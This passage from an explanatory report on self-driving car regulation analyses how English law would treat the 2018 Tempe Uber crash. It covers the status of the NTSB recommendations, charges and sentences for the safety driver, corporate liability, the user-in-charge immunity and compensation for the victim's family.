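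The US government was also developing safety requirements for how self-driving vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), and in September it published a national strategy that promised both safety and less red tape.

### What happened to the Tempe recommendations

Neither NHTSA nor Arizona has adopted what the NTSB asked of them after Elaine Herzberg's death. As of 21 April 2026, the NTSB listed both recommendations to NHTSA, on compulsory safety self-assessments and on evaluating them, as "Open – Unacceptable Response". In 2020 NHTSA had asked the NTSB to class its response as acceptable, and promised to reconsider the idea once experts agreed on how to judge self-assessments. In a letter about driverless lorries, the NTSB (2023) wrote that NHTSA was "failing to provide the safeguards necessary" to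 keep the risks of road testing low.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's two recommendations to Arizona, on a proper application process and expert review, are listed as "Open – Await Response" more than six years after the board made them. The board had already criticised the state in 2019 for doing nothing about these issues since the crash, according to Eckert Seamans' *NTSB Shares Investigation Findings and Recommendations Regarding March 2018 Uber ATG Fatality*.

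The board had more success with the association of state vehicle officials, which it had asked to encourage other states to adopt the same safeguards. It closed that recommendation in December 2020 as "Acceptable Action". The status means the association acted on the request, and does not show that the states followed its advice. The NTSB still finds that many states have no requirements for managing the risks of testing.

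In a related recommendation from April 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA to check how well developers' safety plans dealt with school buses. It rates NHTSA's response to that as unacceptable too. Six years after the recommendation, NHTSA was investigating Waymo over school buses. Reviewing the plans might not have exposed the fault, but it would have given officials a reason to ask about it before the cars encountered children on the road.

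The board has also kept pressing for rules on human supervisors. In its 2023 letter, the NTSB rejected the federal lorry regulator's view that a licensed driver behind the wheel is enough for vehicles up to Level 3, and suggested that limits on drivers' hours might not suit people whose job is to monitor a machine. It also described a minor crash in Las Vegas in which the attendant on a self-driving shuttle was paying attention but had no ordinary controls for taking over. In 2026 the board asked NHTSA to require driver-assistance cars to add up a driver's short glances away from the road, and to detect whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight.

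### Convicting the company for the driving

France holds the manufacturer criminally responsible for what its car does, which is one of the two most important differences from Britain. Britain will treat the same driving as a traffic infraction. A British court could convict the company of corporate manslaughter, but only if somebody died and the company's management had been grossly at fault. French prosecutors need to prove only ordinary negligence, and can also bring a case when the victim survives.

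The French approach gives a bereaved family a public trial over the collision itself, which the British scheme does not guarantee. In France, victims can also join the criminal case and claim damages in it. An investigating judge can order experts to examine the software, so the family has less need to pay for its own.

The French threat to manufacturers may be weaker than it looks, however. When the ordinance appeared, the maximum fine for a company convicted of the basic offence of causing death was €375,000, a small sum for a car manufacturer. Two of the models British ministers are considering would allow penalties of at least £17.5 million. French prosecutors must also find negligence in the development of the software.

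Britain's worry that criminal penalties would discourage companies from reporting on themselves is a good reason not to criminalise minor infractions, which often only the company can see. It is a weaker reason when someone dies, because the police will know about the death anyway. Britain could therefore add an offence of negligently causing death through an authorised vehicle's driving and still receive most of these reports. Engineers might still be more guarded with the regulator after a fatal crash, despite the limits on using their answers in court.

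### Approving vehicles before or after they reach the road

Britain will not let a vehicle drive itself until the government has judged it safe enough, while the American federal government waits for a defect to appear before it acts. Germany and France also require approval in advance.

The American approach has produced results much sooner. Waymo's cars had driven tens of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel before Britain authorised a single vehicle, and no test track could have provided the same evidence. Recalls can also work quickly when a company can update a whole fleet's software at once.

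The drawback is that other road users take part in the experiment without agreeing to it. They also depend on each company's caution, because federal law applies equally to a careful developer and to one like Uber in 2018.

Advance approval is most useful for newcomers with little public record, and Britain can ask them for evidence that the first American developers could not have had. It is less useful against rare situations that an examiner would not think to test, such as a particular layout of closed motorway lanes. Britain will depend on the same kind of reports, investigations and software corrections as the US regulator, NHTSA, to deal with these, so ministers will need staff who can spot a pattern in the first few incidents.

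## The Tempe crash judged by British rules

If Uber's test car had killed Elaine Herzberg in London this year, the police would probably have started with the safety driver, as the police in Tempe did. A conviction would probably have brought a heavier sentence than the three years' probation that the Tempe driver, Rafaela Vasquez, received. Under the full scheme, the person in the driving seat could have no criminal liability for the death, even if the car drove in exactly the same way, provided ministers had authorised the car.

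Suppose the crash had happened in England, with the car's legal status changed but the other facts the same, including the programme that prosecutors said the driver was watching. Herzberg would have broken no law by crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing.

### A trial car with a safety driver

The safety driver is legally the driver, although no British court has ruled on a case in which software was steering. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic* guidance, for prosecutors in England and Wales, distinguishes careless from dangerous driving partly by how long and how deliberate the distraction was. A moment's inattention while using a phone may be careless driving, but being "avoidably and dangerously distracted" for longer may make the driving dangerous.

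Vasquez looked down for about a third of the trip, including about five of the last six seconds, so British prosecutors would probably charge her with causing death by dangerous driving. Her lawyers said she was reading work messages that Uber required her to monitor, so she could argue that she was not "avoidably" distracted. A jury that accepted this might convict her only of causing death by careless driving.

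Under the guidance, prosecutors must ignore a driver's special skill or lack of it, so the Uber safety driver's training would not raise the standard expected of her. But they must consider what the driver knew, and a safety driver knows that the software is unfinished.

Prosecutors would also have to prove that her driving caused the death. It need not be the only or main cause, but they must show that the death would not have happened without it. The NTSB found that an attentive person would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, which might not be enough for a jury that has to be sure. The Tempe police calculation that a driver watching the road could have stopped more than 42 feet short would help the prosecution more.

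Herzberg's own conduct would be a poor defence. What Car?'s *Text-death driver sentenced to prison* describes an older case in which a texting driver killed a cyclist who had gone through a red light. The court still convicted the driver of causing death by dangerous driving and sentenced her to four years in prison. Kent Police's *Dangerous driver jailed for killing man on the M20* (2025) reports the conviction of a driver who had been using WhatsApp and killed a pedestrian on a motorway, where few drivers expect to meet one.

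### The likely sentence

The Sentencing Council's *Causing death by dangerous driving*, the guideline for judges in England and Wales, puts prolonged phone use or inattention in the most serious of three categories, with a starting point of 12 years in prison and a range of 8 to 18. Shorter phone use falls in the middle category, which starts at six years. A judge can increase the sentence because the victim was a pedestrian or the driving was commercial, and reduce it if the victim or a third party contributed significantly to the death. Uber could arguably count as such a third party.

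Four recent defendants who admitted this offence received between four and ten years:

- Ten years for a lorry driver who hit a car on the M58, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Lorry driver jailed after causing fatal crash while looking at pornography* (2025).
- Eight years for a man who drove into queueing traffic at 70 mph, as ITV News' *Driver watching TikTok as he crashed into traffic on A12 in Essex* (2026) reports.
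- Six years and eight months for a woman who killed a cyclist. The cycling news site road.cc reported that she had locked and unlocked her phone ten times in about 24 minutes.
- Four years and three months for a driver who had just finished a video call, in Lincolnshire Police's *Woman sentenced to four years and three months in prison* (2026).

The cyclist's case is the closest to Tempe because that driver also kept returning to her phone during a drive of about 20 minutes. Unlike Vasquez, none of the four drivers was supervising software. A judge might treat that difference as mitigating, since people are bad at supervising software, or as aggravating, since Vasquez was paid to watch.

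An early guilty plea normally takes a third off a sentence, which would reduce the two starting points to eight and four years before any other adjustment. Vasquez faced four to eight years on her original charge in Arizona.

The safety driver avoided prison by pleading guilty to a lesser offence. In England, a senior prosecutor must approve any such deal in a fatal case and should consider the interests of the victim's family. The nearest equivalent would be a plea to causing death by careless driving. The Sentencing Council's 2022 draft of *Causing death by careless or inconsiderate driving* allowed sentences from a community order to four years in prison. An outcome like Arizona's would therefore be possible, but only if prosecutors dropped the dangerous driving charge.

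### The company behind the safety driver

British prosecutors might have treated Uber differently from those in Arizona. The Crown Prosecution Service tells its prosecutors to review whether an employer also committed an offence when someone was driving for work. It says the way an employer requires drivers to work can amount to corporate manslaughter if it helped cause a death. Such cases go to its Special Crime Division, and prosecutors should contact the Health and Safety Executive early.

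A manslaughter charge against Uber would be hard to prove. The prosecution could point to the solo shifts, the unchecked video and the operations manager's warning five days before the crash. Uber would reply that it banned phones, trained its drivers and dismissed some who disobeyed. To convict, the jury would have to find that failures by senior managers caused the death even though the driver had chosen to look away.

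A health and safety charge looks easier to prove, because the company would have to show that it could not reasonably have done more. Within nine months of the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and reconnected Volvo's automatic braking, which suggests it could have done more. It is doubtful whether anybody would bring the charge after a road collision.

Under British law today, the case would therefore still focus on the safety driver, as it did in Arizona. The guidance makes it more likely that somebody would examine the company's conduct, but the case against the driver is simpler and rests on evidence the police collect after any fatal collision.

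The government's other powers are weak. If the car was carrying paying passengers in London, Transport for London could suspend the operator's licence. If it was only testing, there would usually be no permit to withdraw, whereas Arizona's governor could suspend Uber's permission to test. The Department for Transport expects companies to write a detailed safety case before a trial, but this is only guidance. Uber's division had no formal safety plan and might have struggled to write such a case.

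The car's insurer would pay Herzberg's family once they showed that the driver was negligent, which would be easy here. A court would probably reduce the damages because Herzberg crossed in front of a car, but by less than half. In 2003 the Court of Appeal said that judges would rarely find a pedestrian more to blame than the driver unless the pedestrian had moved suddenly into the car's path, and Herzberg was walking steadily.

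The compensation might still be much smaller than the low millions of dollars that her husband and daughter received. English law gives a bereaved spouse a fixed award of about £15,000. Relatives can also claim for the financial support they have lost, so the total depends heavily on what the dead person earned.

The police would investigate, and a coroner would open an inquest. A coroner normally waits for any criminal trial to finish and may then decide not to resume the inquest. If the driver pleaded guilty, as happened in Arizona, the public might never hear the evidence about the company.

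### An authorised car with a user-in-charge

Ministers ought to refuse authorisation to software like Uber's, but an examiner could miss the fault. Suppose one did, and the person in the driving seat was a user-in-charge watching the programme on the built-in screen.

Because the car had passed the self-driving test, that person would commit no driving offence through the same inattention that could put a safety driver in prison for years.

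Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched the system off. A user-in-charge who did this would lose that status while the car was still about 35 centimetres from Herzberg. The user-in-charge would keep the immunity, because section 47 of the UK Parliament's 2024 Act also covers the results of the car's earlier driving, and nobody could fault a fiftieth of a second of steering.

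The family's claim should survive the switch-off too, since the car was driving itself when it caused the collision.

The authorised self-driving entity would answer to the regulator for a traffic infraction, because a human who failed to brake for a visible pedestrian would at least be driving carelessly, an offence that requires no proof of intent. Ministers could fine the company, order it to correct the software, and suspend the self-driving feature, perhaps only for night driving.

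Prosecutors would have to charge the company either over false or withheld safety information, or under the general law on manslaughter and workplace safety. TaxiPoint's *What happens if an autonomous vehicle causes death or serious injury?* reports that the transport minister Simon Lightwood, answering a parliamentary question on this, pointed to a "duty of candour" that companies and their senior managers owe the government. He mentioned no offence of killing somebody through bad automated driving.

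### An authorised driverless taxi

If nobody were in the driving seat, there would be no user-in-charge whose attention mattered. The authorised self-driving entity would face the same sanctions as before. The licensed operator would probably not be sanctioned for the collision itself, because Uber's system gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for a control room to react. The operator could still break its licence conditions afterwards, for instance by failing to respond when the car reported the crash.

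A driverless taxi operating before late 2027 would be treated differently. The law firm Jones Day (2026) describes the government's pilot scheme as the first lawful route to fully driverless commercial services. In a pilot, the regulator would rely mainly on its power over the permit, and the family might have to prove negligence or a defect.

The last two columns of the table are based on the full scheme. "Settled" means the law is in force and reasonably clear. "Enacted" means the answer depends on provisions not yet in force. "Guess" means the answer is a prediction of what prosecutors or courts would do.

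| | Trial car with a safety driver | Authorised car with a user-in-charge | Authorised driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a driver? | Yes, the safety driver (settled, though untested in court) | Nobody answers as driver for how the car drives (enacted) | No (enacted) |
| Who could face charges? | Safety driver, for causing death by dangerous driving (guess); company, for a health and safety offence (guess) | Not the user-in-charge (enacted); company, for hiding information (enacted) or manslaughter (settled offence, but a conviction is a guess) | Company, as for the user-in-charge car |
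| What could the regulator do to the company? | Act on a passenger licence, if there is one (settled) | Fine it, order changes or suspend the car (enacted); that the car committed an infraction (guess) | The same, plus action against the operator if it broke its own rules (enacted) |
| Who pays the family first? | Car's insurer, after proof of negligence (settled) | Car's insurer, without proof of fault (enacted) | Car's insurer, without proof of fault (enacted) |
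| Would the family's damages be reduced? | Probably, by less than half (guess) | Probably, by less than half (guess) | Probably, by less than half (guess) |
| Who investigates? | Police and coroner (settled); Health and Safety Executive (guess) | Police and coroner (settled); regulator and inspectors (enacted) | Police and coroner (settled); regulator and inspectors (enacted) |

### If the car had asked for help 1.2 seconds before impact

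A transition demand issued when Uber's software first registered an emergency would not shift responsibility in any of the three versions, because it would leave too little time for anyone to take over and stop the car.

The safety driver would remain liable, because the law expected her to be watching the road before the demand to take control. The demand might help her lawyers criticise the company, since under the trialling code drivers should have sufficient notice to resume control.

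A user-in-charge would keep the immunity until the response period ended. If that period were ten seconds, the immunity would still apply at impact even if the car had told the person to take over when it first detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds earlier. A company could not avoid this by setting a one-second period, because Section 7 of the UK Parliament's Act directs ministers to require enough time for the person to prepare and take over, and to require the car to keep driving safely until then. A fatal collision during the period would be evidence against the company.

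If the demand had come much earlier, for example 15 seconds before the impact, a user-in-charge who ignored it would have lost the immunity five seconds before the impact, unless the car had failed to deal safely with the lack of a response. A driverless taxi would have nobody to answer a demand.

### If the company had hidden the relabelling fault

Concealment would matter most if the car had been authorised. If the company knew that its software discarded a person's movement history whenever it reclassified them, but told the regulator that the software reliably predicted the paths of people crossing the road, it would have given false safety information under section 24. It would probably also have committed the aggravated offence in section 25, because an honest account would have disclosed a greater risk of the kind of collision that then happened.

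The company would face an unlimited fine, and managers who agreed to the deception would face up to 14 years in prison. The person it had nominated to answer for its information could also be guilty, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing*. If the company had kept quiet about the fault without saying anything false, prosecutors would first have to show that a rule or an information notice required it to disclose the fault.

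The effect on a trial car is much weaker. Section 24 applies only to companies that hold one of the new legal roles or are applying for one, and running a trial requires neither. A company that was testing cars while it applied for authorisation could be guilty of lying in its application. But the aggravated offence would not cover a death in the trial, because that offence applies only if an authorised feature was switched on. Prosecutors would have to use the hidden fault as evidence of manslaughter or a health and safety offence.

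The concealment would not excuse a safety driver who was watching television, though it might shorten her sentence. It would not change what the family receives from the insurer either. If the car were authorised, the insurer could recover that money from the manufacturer much more easily, because the manufacturer could hardly argue that nobody could have discovered the defect.

### If somebody had deliberately disabled emergency braking

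This is close to what happened in Tempe, although Uber gave technical reasons for limiting its own system's braking and switching off Volvo's. If senior managers had instead made these changes to make the ride smoother or save money, the case for corporate manslaughter would be stronger.

In a trial, the change would not take responsibility away from the safety driver and could even make her position worse. Courts consider what a driver knew, and someone who knows that the car will not brake in an emergency has more reason to watch the road.

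If the car had been authorised, the company would face a heavier regulatory penalty and might lose its authorisation. It would also commit the information offence if it had told the regulator that the brakes worked normally. The user-in-charge would remain immune, since nobody could expect them to notice a hidden software setting.

An owner who disabled the braking and then sat in the driving seat as the user-in-charge might keep the immunity for the way the car drove, because deliberate interference ends it only if the feature is working outside its authorised places or conditions. But prosecutors could charge the owner with the section 54 offence of using a car in a dangerous state, and the court could take into account that the owner knew the braking was disabled.
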